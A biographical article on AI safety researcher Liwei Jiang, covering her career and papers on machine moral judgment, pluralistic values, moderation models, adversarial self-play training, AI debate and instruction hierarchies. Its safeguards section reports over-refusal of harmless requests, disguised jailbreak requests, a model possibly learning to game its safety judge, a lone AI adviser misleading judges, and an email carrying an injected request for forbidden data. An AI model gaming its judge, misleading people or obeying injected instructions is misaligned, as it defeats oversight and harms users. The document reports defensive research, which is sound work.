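# Liwei Jiang: Education, Research Career and Main Papers

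## Education, research posts, collaborators and honors

Liwei Jiang (姜力炜) is a computer scientist who works on the safety of language models. As of May 2026, she was a research scientist at NVIDIA in Santa Clara, California, and had just defended her PhD at the University of Washington. Her two best-known works are Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments about situations people describe to it, and "Artificial Hivemind", a study of how similar language models' answers are. "Artificial Hivemind" won a best paper award in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

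Jiang works on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with their values. Since about 2022, she has worked on pluralistic alignment, which allows for people holding different values instead of using one averaged standard. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a dissertation from the same research group, criticized most earlier alignment work for treating human preferences as uniform.

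She shares her name with other researchers, including a Liwei Jiang who works on optimization, received a PhD from Cornell in 2024 and was due to join Purdue University as an assistant professor in August 2025.

### Colby, Stanford and the first year in Seattle

Jiang entered Colby College, a liberal arts college in Waterville, Maine, in September 2015 and graduated summa cum laude in computer science and mathematics in January 2019. She began doing research as an undergraduate and, according to her website, was a research intern at Stanford University from June 2017 to September 2019. There she worked on educational chatbots with James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers. QuizBot taught factual knowledge through conversation and adapted to the learner. EnglishBot gave second-language learners conversation practice, and a smaller project, BookBuddy, turned digital reading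 material into spoken language lessons. From July to September 2019, she was also a visiting student at the Future Laboratory of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Jiang is the second of nine authors on the QuizBot paper (2019). Computer scientists customarily list the person who did most of the work first and the senior researcher who supervised it last. When several people share a role, a symbol beside their names marks them as equal contributors. Jiang is one of three equal lead authors on EnglishBot (2021).

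She started her PhD at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering in September 2019, on a first-year fellowship, and at first continued the same kind of work. Until August 2020, she worked with James Fogarty, a professor there, on tools that help people with migraine track their symptoms. The resulting paper, *MigraineTracker* (Sefidgar, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), describes a prototype app in which patients first state what they want to find out and then record data to suit that goal. According to the abstract, which Pistorius (2024) reprinted in a University of Washington department's conference announcement, ten patients used the app for more than twelve months on average, working with three clinicians, and the researchers held 50 interview sessions. Patients pursued several kinds of goal, revised them over time, and drew insights they could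 act on. These findings concern the experience of using the app and don't show whether patients had fewer migraines.

### Ai2, then NVIDIA

Jiang changed subject in April 2020, when she became a research assistant to Yejin Choi, an Allen School professor known for work on common sense in AI, who became her PhD adviser. In June she also joined the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) as a student researcher. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute in Seattle that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It is separate from the university's Allen School, which is also named after him, though many people have held posts at both. Choi was one of them, and the Allen School described her as senior research manager of Ai2's Mosaic project, the team that Jiang joined.

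Jiang stayed with Mosaic for four years, during which she did most of her doctoral research. Her first paper as lead author there, *"I'm Not Mad"* (2021), is about which commonsense inferences hold when a statement is negated, such as whether a person who is not angry with a friend would still be likely to avoid that friend. Delphi followed in October 2021. Jiang and her colleagues made it by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case people's moral judgments. Over the next two years, she contributed to methods for steering what a language model writes and for using one model to generate training data for another.

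In August 2024 she moved to Ai2's AllenNLP team, which works on language processing more broadly. According to her May 2025 *Curriculum Vitae*, her student post there ended in December 2024, and she then became a research collaborator of the team.

By then Choi had left for Stanford, where she is now a professor, and had also taken a research post at NVIDIA. Jiang became a visiting researcher with Choi at Stanford in early 2025, and that March she began an internship with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails team, which builds software to keep chatbots within limits their operators set. Erick Galinkin and Christopher Parisien supervised her there. The internship lasted a year and led directly to the research scientist post, which she took up in April 2026, a month before her defense.

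In April 2026, Jiang posted the slides, statements and CV from her 2025–26 academic job search on her website. In May, the only current position she listed there was the one at NVIDIA.

### Collaborators, students and workshops

Jiang listed 48 papers on her website in May 2026. She is the first-named author of six and shares the lead on four more, so someone else led most of them. On the four shared papers, her name comes second on her website but first in her 2025 CV. Equal contributors often move their own name to the front on a CV, which doesn't mislead readers who notice the symbols marking equal contribution, but the count of her first authorships depends on which list is used.

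Choi is a co-author of 40 of the 48 papers. Ximing Lu is next with 19, including three first-author papers on steering what a language model writes. Nouha Dziri, a researcher at Ai2, co-authored 14. Most of Dziri's work with Jiang is on what language models cannot do or on safeguards for them. *Faith and Fate* (2023) studies problems that need many reasoning steps, and the work on safeguards began in 2024 with WildTeaming and WildGuard.

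Maarten Sap, who received his PhD from the Allen School in 2021 and now teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, has co-written 13 papers with Jiang. Since 2022 they have worked together on how a chatbot should respond when a user says something harmful, on explaining to content moderators why a post is offensive, and on moderation in languages other than English. Sap and Yulia Tsvetkov, an Allen School professor, were on the dissertation committee that Jiang listed in 2025. Tsvetkov's four papers with Jiang include a test of models' cultural knowledge and an argument about political neutrality in AI. The other committee members were Oren Etzioni, who was Ai2's first chief executive, Lucy Lu Wang of the university's Information School, and Choi, Jiang's adviser.

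Taylor Sorensen, another of Choi's doctoral students and a co-author of nine papers with Jiang, contributed most to the work on differing values. Jiang counts him among the students she mentored, from September 2022 to August 2023, while the two were building Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties at stake in a situation. Sorensen was first author of the Kaleido paper and Jiang was second. He was also first author of the position paper that came out of it, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), on which she was eighth of twelve authors. Jiang therefore helped found this line of research, but its best-known paper is mainly Sorensen's work. Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist who studies moral judgment, worked with both of them on Kaleido and on a later study of individual people's values. She also co-authored the Delphi paper and was senior author of SafetyAnalyst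 (2025), a tool that weighs the harms and benefits of answering a request.

Jiang's CV lists 20 students she had mentored by May 2025, eight of them in PhD programs and the rest undergraduates or master's students. Several led papers with her. Kavel Rao, an undergraduate when she began mentoring him in January 2022, was joint lead author with her of a 2023 paper about how context changes a moral judgment. He then worked on both WildTeaming and WildGuard, and won his department's award for the best senior thesis in 2024. Yu Ying (Kelly) Chiu, a master's student in linguistics, was first author of two papers, one on cultural knowledge and one on everyday dilemmas. Mickel Liu, a junior PhD student, was joint lead author with Jiang of a paper on a method in which a language model learns by attacking and defending itself. Jiang also did a good deal of classroom teaching. In early 2024 she was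 head teaching assistant for Choi's course on natural language processing, which had more than 230 students, and helped redesign it around language models.

Jiang has helped organize workshops closely related to her research. The first, at NeurIPS in 2023, brought AI researchers together with moral philosophers and psychologists. Two more, at NeurIPS in 2024 and the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025, were on socially responsible language modeling. She was also an organizer of two workshops planned for July 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML in Seoul, one on creative work by people and AI together and one on pluralistic alignment. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic AI* announcement lists nine organizing committee members, including Jiang, Sap and Sorensen.

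### Research aims

Jiang gives the fullest account of her research aims in the research statement from her job search, *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*. She describes the central problem as "building AI systems that align with human morality, values, and needs" while people still disagree about all three. She divides her work into three areas: modeling human morality and differing values, building safeguards for language models, and what she calls coevolution.

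The last and least familiar of these starts from Jiang's complaint that alignment has so far run in one direction, from human judgments into machines. She also wants to study AI systems that improve each other, AI that adds to what people can do, and arrangements in which people and AI both learn. The teaching chatbots and the migraine app can be seen as early examples of AI extending human abilities. This interpretation is retrospective, since the projects began before she worked on alignment, but it makes sense of her interest in ordinary users from 2017 to the present. She proposes a "Human–AI Coevolution Arena", a shared platform where researchers could measure how people and AI systems change as they work together over time. She also wants to build AI that helps with scientific discovery, and to extend alignment from single models to groups of interacting agents and to systems that act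 in the physical world.

### Awards and grants

Five of Jiang's papers have won awards, and her part in them varies a great deal.

| Venue | Award | Paper | Jiang's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2022 | Best Paper | NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding | Fourth of 12, one of seven equal contributors in that group |
| EMNLP 2023 | Outstanding Paper | SODA | Third of 12 |
| CHI 2024 | Best Paper | MigraineTracker | Fourth of 12 |
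| Workshop on AI agents, COLM 2025 | Outstanding Paper | Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning | Second of seven, equal lead with Mickel Liu |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Best Paper | Artificial Hivemind | First of ten |

NAACL and EMNLP are conferences on language processing, and CHI is the leading conference on how people use computers. The NAACL paper is about making a language model meet conditions, such as using certain words, by estimating whether a half-written sentence can still meet them. SODA is a collection of more than a million conversations generated by a language model for training chatbots.

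The NeurIPS award best reflects Jiang's own work. The Allen School (2026) credited her with leading the project, which is consistent with her being first author. She also co-led the paper that won the workshop prize, although workshops are smaller events attached to conferences and their prizes are less prestigious. She contributed to the other three papers, but someone else led those projects.

Jiang's 2025 CV lists the CHI award as "Outstanding Paper," while her website lists it as "Best Paper." Pistorius confirms that it was a Best Paper Award, which CHI gives to the top 1% of submissions. The next award down, an honorable mention, goes to the top 5%.

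Colby named Jiang a Julius Seelye Bixler Scholar, a distinction for its top-ranking students, three years in a row, and she was elected to the honor society Phi Beta Kappa as a junior. She held the Anne Dinning–Michael Wolf Endowed Regental Fellowship in her first year in Seattle. In 2025, one of her research proposals passed the first round of selection for a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship.

Jiang lists one grant. In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, awarded her 100,000 hours of computing time on NVIDIA H100 chips through its AI2050 program, for research on pluralistic alignment. That is enough to run 100 chips continuously for about six weeks.

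## Experiments on machine moral judgment and differing human values

Jiang's work on moral judgment began with a model that gives one verdict on each situation and then moved toward ways of representing disagreement. She and her co-authors released that model, Delphi, in October 2021 with a public demo and a preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021). They wanted to know whether a language model could predict the moral judgments people make about everyday life. According to the contributor list in the preprint's July 2022 revision, Jiang led the design and development, compiled the training data, and ran most of the evaluations with one or two colleagues at a time.

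### Building Delphi

Earlier researchers in machine ethics mostly tried to give machines a small set of moral principles. Jiang and colleagues used examples instead, because principles conflict in real situations, such as when a lie protects someone's feelings. People also disagree about which principles are right, so scientists who chose them would be imposing their own values. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls had proposed a similar method of collecting many people's judgments of particular cases and looking for the patterns they share.

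Jiang compiled the examples from five existing datasets into a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The labels came from annotators who had been paid to label or write examples for the original datasets, and she collected no new judgments.

| Source | What it contains | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Judgments of actions in situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
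| Moral Stories | Moral and immoral actions in short stories written by annotators | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with the less ethical one marked | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts rated for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut everyday scenarios | 20,948 |

The total of about 1.67 million comes from far fewer separate human judgments. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 "rules of thumb" (for example, that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m.). The researchers turned descriptions into questions, added background to some of them, and reversed rules into statements the model should reject. Each action from Moral Stories appears in six forms.

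They then fine-tuned Unicorn, a version of Google's T5 model with extra training on commonsense questions, to produce Delphi. The model has 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When a user describes a situation or asks about one, Delphi returns a class (good, bad or discretionary, i.e. up to the person) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". When a user enters a claim, such as that women cannot be scientists, Delphi returns agreement or disagreement with an accompanying phrase.

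### Accuracy, context and bias

Delphi chose the same class as the annotators for 80.4% of the situations kept out of training. Agreement rose to 93.5% when the researchers merged "good" and "discretionary", so that confusing the two no longer counted as an error. They also had three annotators check each of 1,000 written answers about situations and 1,000 about claims. By majority vote, the annotators accepted 91.2% of the answers about situations and 94.3% of those about claims, which average to the paper's headline figure of 92.8%.

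The paper compared Delphi with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The introduction reports 92.8% for Delphi and 60.2% for GPT-3, but the lower figure matches the average of GPT-3's automatic classification scores, which annotators did not check. GPT-3 reached 82.8% on the human-checked measure with 30 worked examples in its prompt, so ten points is the fairer estimate of Delphi's lead.

Delphi was better at taking account of details. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The last two descriptions differ by one verb, so the output can't have depended only on the words "killing" or "child". On 259 cases of this kind, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time and the best version of GPT-3 75.4%, though the researchers wrote the cases themselves.

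This ability seems to have come more from the variety of the training examples than from their number. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on a random 1% of the Norm Bank, which included many detailed situations. It outperformed the same model trained only on bare situations, even though the bare situations made up about 7% of the data.

To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and Maarten Sap paired each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing about 8,000 statements, such as one saying that poor people have the right to own property. They counted any failure to recognize a right as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall and on 6.1% of those about social and economic status, but on none about gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the overall failure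 rate fell to 0.19%.

That drop makes the result hard to interpret. Some of the original errors may accurately describe a world in which poor people's rights are not respected. Prejudice is also easy to avoid when judging formal statements of rights, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how Delphi would judge a story that mentions someone's race or poverty in passing.

The researchers also trained a revised model, Delphi+, on 78,131 additional queries from the demo, after annotators had corrected Delphi's answers. Many of these queries were about race, gender and other identities. Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.68% on the original statements, about half of Delphi's.

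### The critique by Talat and colleagues

A month after the release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the whole project rested on a mistake. Their central example is a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. Moral questions have no such answer, they argued, and the average judgment often reflects only what the majority currently believes. Majorities have accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe they still hold prejudices against Roma people. Societies change such views through argument, which a model trained on existing opinions leaves out.

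They also rejected the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. Descriptive ethics reports people's moral beliefs, while normative ethics concerns how people ought to act. They argued that a model that responds to a new situation with "it's wrong" is making a normative judgment, whatever its makers intend. Nobody is accountable for that judgment either, since no annotator made it and the model can't be held responsible.

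Other objections concerned the data. Some of the judgments aren't about morality, such as whether to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a question of prudence. The annotators of the source datasets, where their backgrounds were known, were mostly white and living in the United States, although Jiang and colleagues had called their data diverse. Talat and colleagues thought researchers would do better to make machines safe without giving them moral judgment, much as engineers made cars safer by adding seat belts.

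Members of the public also found problems with Delphi, whose demo had received more than four million queries by July 2022. Jiang and colleagues, citing press coverage from 2021, called its performance "surprisingly good, yet unsurprisingly biased". Talat and colleagues declined to reprint the most offensive outputs, which they said others had already documented well. Among the errors listed in the July 2022 revision, Delphi rated genocide as okay "if it creates jobs" and torturing a cat as okay if others don't see it. It rated practicing drums as okay at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. Delphi's ability to respond to details meant that irrelevant details could change its verdict too.

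### Replies and revisions

In that revision, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. The survey's organizers publish majority opinions without endorsing them, and the researchers said readers should treat Delphi's outputs the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a survey report includes the question, the population and the percentage who chose each answer, while Delphi's demo showed only a verdict, often on a situation no annotator had seen.

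Their reply about disagreement among moral judgments is stronger. Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments can't add up to a consistent moral system. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them, along with general principles, until the two fit together, a process Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They conceded that Delphi doesn't carry out this process, so their argument supports collecting varied judgments more than Delphi's verdicts.

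The revision also added Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, as a co-author. The original preprint had ten authors, and Talat and colleagues had criticized the project for drawing almost entirely on computer scientists. The researchers moved the comparison of two actions, one of Delphi's three original functions, to an appendix and said it was not an intended use. They accepted that learning from examples reproduces shared prejudices unless researchers add top-down principles, and offered Delphi+ as a first attempt to address this.

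Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi should not serve as an "independent moral authority or source of ethical advice for humans". The demo already carried a similar disclaimer in 2021. They supported using Delphi as a component of other systems, and showed that it helped a hate speech detector learn from a few hundred examples.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed article in January 2025. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as drawing on 1.75 million judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the US. This total may be higher than the 2022 figure because it includes the demo queries used for Delphi+, which number about as many as the increase. The survey repeats two earlier criticisms, that the annotators came from too narrow a group and that the researchers did not clearly separate describing moral views from prescribing them.

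### Value Kaleidoscope

The next study, which produced Kaleido, used situations that people had typed into Delphi's demo. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) filtered 1.3 million of these situations down to 31,000. They then prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each one. They defined a value as something people pursue or cherish, a right as a claim a person has on others, and a duty as something a person owes to others. GPT-4 also labeled each item as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either. For example, when someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

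The result was ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 such items. In a check of a tenth of the dataset, all three annotators approved 91% of the items. They suggested missing items only 0.35% of the time, but that isn't strong evidence that the dataset is complete, because they seemed to find it hard to think of any. The researchers also asked 613 people of varied backgrounds, all living in the United States, whether they agreed with a sample of the items, and found no significant differences between groups.

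Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The full system generates 100 candidate items for a situation, discards those it scores as irrelevant and removes near-duplicates. Annotators preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's 58% of the time. Length probably helped, since Kaleido's lists averaged 8.3 items to GPT-4's 7.0. When the researchers set a 3-billion-parameter version to produce only five items, annotators preferred its lists just 39% of the time.

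Kaleido can still produce a verdict, by adding up the items:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *a* is the action and *v* is one value, right or duty. R is how relevant *v* is, and V is how far *v* supports or opposes the action. A user who rejects one of the values can set its weight to zero and see what changes. On four parts of the Norm Bank, these verdicts were right 48% to 78% of the time, compared with 78% to 87% for Delphi, which had been trained on that data. Kaleido's verdicts also tended to be less certain on situations that people had marked as ambiguous or controversial, although it had not been trained to detect controversy.

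Kaleido lets people see which considerations conflict and argue about how much each should count. This partly addresses the criticism that Delphi reduced disagreement to a single verdict. But the considerations come from GPT-4 rather than public debate, and Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings (0.25 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Predicting one person's values

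Kaleido doesn't show which considerations a particular person would put first. The position paper that grew out of that work has terms for this difference. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
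- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can faithfully take on a particular perspective when directed to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Kaleido is closest to the Overton kind. Jiang's next study as lead author applied steerability to individuals. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), which appeared at the language processing conference ACL in 2025, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues argued that sorting people by nationality, age or religion hides differences within each group and can lead to stereotyping.

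The researchers used data from the World Values Survey, which they had also compared Delphi to. They rewrote its 253 questions about values as statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and matched them to the answers of 93,279 people. They then gave a model up to 200 statements that one person had chosen and asked it to predict which statements the same person chose on 39 other questions. They tested these predictions for 800 people, with three different sets of 39 questions.

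Models from 2024 did poorly. In the easier version of the test, which merges degrees of agreement, random guessing scored 45%. GPT-4o scored 55% knowing nothing about the person and 63.5% with 200 statements about them. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.7%. Picking the most common answer worldwide, regardless of the individual, scored 65.0%. That method used survey totals that the models lacked, but its score shows how little the models gained from 200 facts about a person.

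The evidence on demographics is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Given only facts such as age, income and religion, GPT-4o scored 60.3%, almost the same as with 50 value statements (60.6%). Adding the demographic facts to the value statements didn't significantly improve the score, which supports Jiang and colleagues' view that such facts can't replace what a person believes. But in the harder version, where the model also had to predict how strongly people held a view, GPT-4o did better with demographics alone (40.7%) than with 200 value statements (35.6%). It may have had trouble using so many statements, since a model trained for the task didn't show the same weakness.

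That model was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. Fine-tuning raised its average accuracy across both versions of the test from 46% to 68%. Taking the majority answer of the most similar people among all the other respondents scored slightly lower, at 67%. Training also made accuracy more even across demographic groups, with the largest gain in South America, where the original model had done worst. The survey answers are still fixed responses to abstract questions. The researchers warned that a system able to predict someone's values could also be used to manipulate them.

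### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to train models directly for the kinds of pluralism in the roadmap. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to include several perspectives in one answer. An earlier method needed a group of models and another model to summarize their output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two benchmarks built from opinion surveys as widely used for distributional pluralism.

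A good match with people's answers can be misleading, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models come close to average human preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but hold them almost without exception where people are divided. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied decisions in organizations. In one of the areas tested, models reached similar accuracy despite differing greatly in how well they followed an organization's own way of deciding, so accuracy alone would not have revealed which values a model was applying.

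*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues more broadly that most tests measure agreement with human values and few check whether a model can identify and apply moral principles. This criticism applies to Delphi's main tests and to the individual values study, which both score a model on whether its answers match the ones people gave.

*NormGym* (2026) tests how well models can state the rule behind their answers. Seven models each tried to learn 50 social norms by interacting with others, and at each of 200 steps a separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded how accurately they stated the norm. Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out that a queue bends to the left, but added two restrictions that weren't part of the rule.

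## Building and testing safeguards for language models

From 2024 on, Jiang also worked on how to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers without making them refuse harmless requests. Two papers that she led or co-led, WildTeaming (2024) and X-Teaming (2025), study how safeguards fail. Their results were used in training and testing the defenses described here.

### WildGuard

WildGuard is a moderation model, a language model that checks conversations between users and other models. Given a prompt and a reply, it labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) treated refusal separately because a harmless reply may or may not be a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a chatbot might explain how, or it might refuse to help with violence. Both replies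 are harmless, but only the first is useful. Ai2 built the tool to score safety tests and to filter live chats without retraining the chatbot. Jiang shared second authorship with Allyson Ettinger, after two joint lead authors.

The training data consists of 86,759 examples, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with replies. They cover 13 kinds of harm, including privacy violations and misinformation. Language models wrote about 87% of the examples, and only 2% came from real users' conversations with chatbots. The researchers included harmless prompts that look dangerous so that the model would learn not to react to alarming words. GPT-4 labeled much of the data. When annotators checked 500 examples, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompts and 95% of those for refusals, but only 82% of those for harmful replies. Rao and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B,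 a small open model, on the data.

They report results as F1 scores, which combine missed harms and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Here is an invented example. Suppose two filters each check 100 prompts, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 16 | 12 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | 8 | 1 |
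| F1 | 32/44 = 0.73 | 24/33 = 0.73 |

A filter that flagged nothing would classify 80 of the 100 prompts correctly, but its F1 score would be zero. This is why researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy when harmful prompts are rare. But F1 counts misses and false alarms equally, while an operator may care much more about one than the other. Filter B therefore gets the same score as Filter A, even though it misses twice as many harmful prompts.

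To test WildGuard, the researchers had three annotators label each of 1,725 prompts and replies. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Task | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best other open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Harmful replies | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuard was about as good as GPT-4, which was much larger and available only as a paid service. It was no better than the best open tool at spotting harmful replies, which was also the task on which the annotators agreed least. The 26.4% improvement in detecting refusals reported in the abstract is over the one open model trained specifically for that task. WildGuard's gain over the best open tool of any kind was 15.5 points.

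Rao and colleagues also tried WildGuard as a live filter on a chatbot with weak safeguards. The chatbot had complied with 79.8% of 2,000 harmful requests written to get past its defenses, and the filter cut this to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.4%. An older filter, Aegis-Guard, also blocked most of the harmful requests, but it made the chatbot refuse 16% of the harmless ones.

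This test favored WildGuard because the researchers had produced the test's disguised requests with the same framework as much of the training data. When they removed the disguised requests from training, WildGuard's F1 score on such prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. The model seems to depend a lot on having seen similar requests, so the 2.4% figure is weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds of requests. Rao and colleagues acknowledged that their mostly synthetic data may not match what real users write, that their examples can't cover every situation, and that other people may disagree with them about which content is harmful.

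By late 2025, users had downloaded WildGuard more than 230,000 times, according to Jiang's *Research Statement*. She also contributed to PolyGuard, a moderation tool for 17 languages. Newer open models have overtaken WildGuard in some respects. For example, Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, works better as a judge in the training method described next. Other developers have moved away from fixed categories of harm. Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails* describes a model that lets each organization write its own definition of unsafe content and adjust the filter's sensitivity. A bank might use it mainly to catch data leaks, and a hospital to catch medical misinformation.

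### Training one model in two roles

To make a chatbot itself safer, rather than add a filter, developers usually collect requests it handles badly and train it to answer them properly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that this keeps developers reacting to failures, because the model learns to handle a fixed set of requests and may fail on others. Jiang and Liu led the paper jointly, and ICML accepted it for 2026.

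Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behavior to earn a higher score. The same model plays both a challenger, which writes requests meant to draw out a bad answer, and a defender, which answers them. WildGuard judges each exchange, and the two roles receive opposite scores for the safety of the answer. The challenger also writes harmless requests that look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

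Liu and colleagues expected joint training to work better because the challenger has to change its approach whenever the defender learns to handle it. They supported this with a game theory result about a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In their simplified game, a refusal always scores zero. A defender at equilibrium must average at least zero, or it would switch to refusing everything. The challenger would switch to any request that scored below that average, so at equilibrium every answer scores zero or more, which counts as safe.

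The guarantee covers only what the judge model considers safe, and the researchers accepted that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. They also added other rewards and training examples that the simplified game doesn't include. The proof gives a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

The researchers trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On the hardest of their fixed tests, the largest Qwen model initially complied with 74.2% of harmful requests. That rate fell to 50.5% with training on a fixed set and to 37.2% with joint training. The standard Llama model's rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The abstract reports improvements of "up to 95%", but a figure that high comes from a test of undisguised requests, where Llama's failure rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

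Joint training made the challenger's requests more varied. When the researchers trained a challenger against a fixed defender, 86% of its requests ended up using a single approach, compared with no more than 30% for any approach under joint training.

The effect on usefulness varied by model. Liu and colleagues had another model compare each chatbot's answers to ordinary instructions with GPT-4o's, and measured how often it preferred the chatbot's. Llama's score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, while the largest Qwen model's rose slightly, from 36.9% to 38.1%. The researchers achieved a better balance between safety and usefulness by mixing ordinary conversations into the training. Without them, Qwen was safer, complying with 27.2% of the harmful requests on the hardest test, but its usefulness score dropped to 21.0%.

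Using WildGuard as the judge raises another concern, since a model could learn to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer, and WildGuard also scored some of the tests. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a model with Qwen3Guard instead. That model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on eight of eleven safety measures, though it was slightly less likely to answer harmless requests. Tests with other judges also showed gains.

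The models were still less secure than their scores on fixed tests suggested. In a test that adjusts its requests during a conversation, the largest Qwen model failed 66% of the time after joint training, down from 76%, and the middle-sized one failed 80% of the time, down from 88%.

### Debate as a way of checking AI

Both projects depend on someone being able to recognize a bad answer, which is harder when an AI system's answer draws on knowledge that person lacks. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and let a person decide between them, on the theory that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

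Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges had to decide whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The researchers took the correct answers from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Jiang was second-to-last of 14 authors, a place that often goes to a second supervisor.

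Each judge gave an initial answer and then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate or talked to a single GPT-4o adviser. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was right about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Single adviser: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
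| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right ten percentage points more often after a debate than after talking to the single adviser. Most of this difference came from people with mainstream views, whom the adviser often misled. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer. Among skeptics, the gain from debate was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

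Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The paper's figures imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than debate. The results therefore give good support for using debate when nobody knows whether an AI system can be trusted, but weaker support for replacing an adviser that is usually reliable.

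Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. After debates, it reached 78.5% accuracy when given the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, compared with 69.8% without this information. The researchers cautioned that their debates were controlled simulations and that results could differ in everyday use or among people outside the United States.

### Ranked instructions and custom rules

At NVIDIA, Jiang worked on a different kind of safeguard, getting a model to follow the rules of whoever deploys it. A chatbot can receive conflicting instructions from several sources. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) ranks the operator's system prompt first, then the user's requests, the earlier conversation, and finally material the model reads through its tools, such as emails or web pages. If an operator forbids sharing project details and an incoming email asks for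 them, the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) attributes many safety problems to models failing to follow this ranking and introduces a dataset for training them to follow it.

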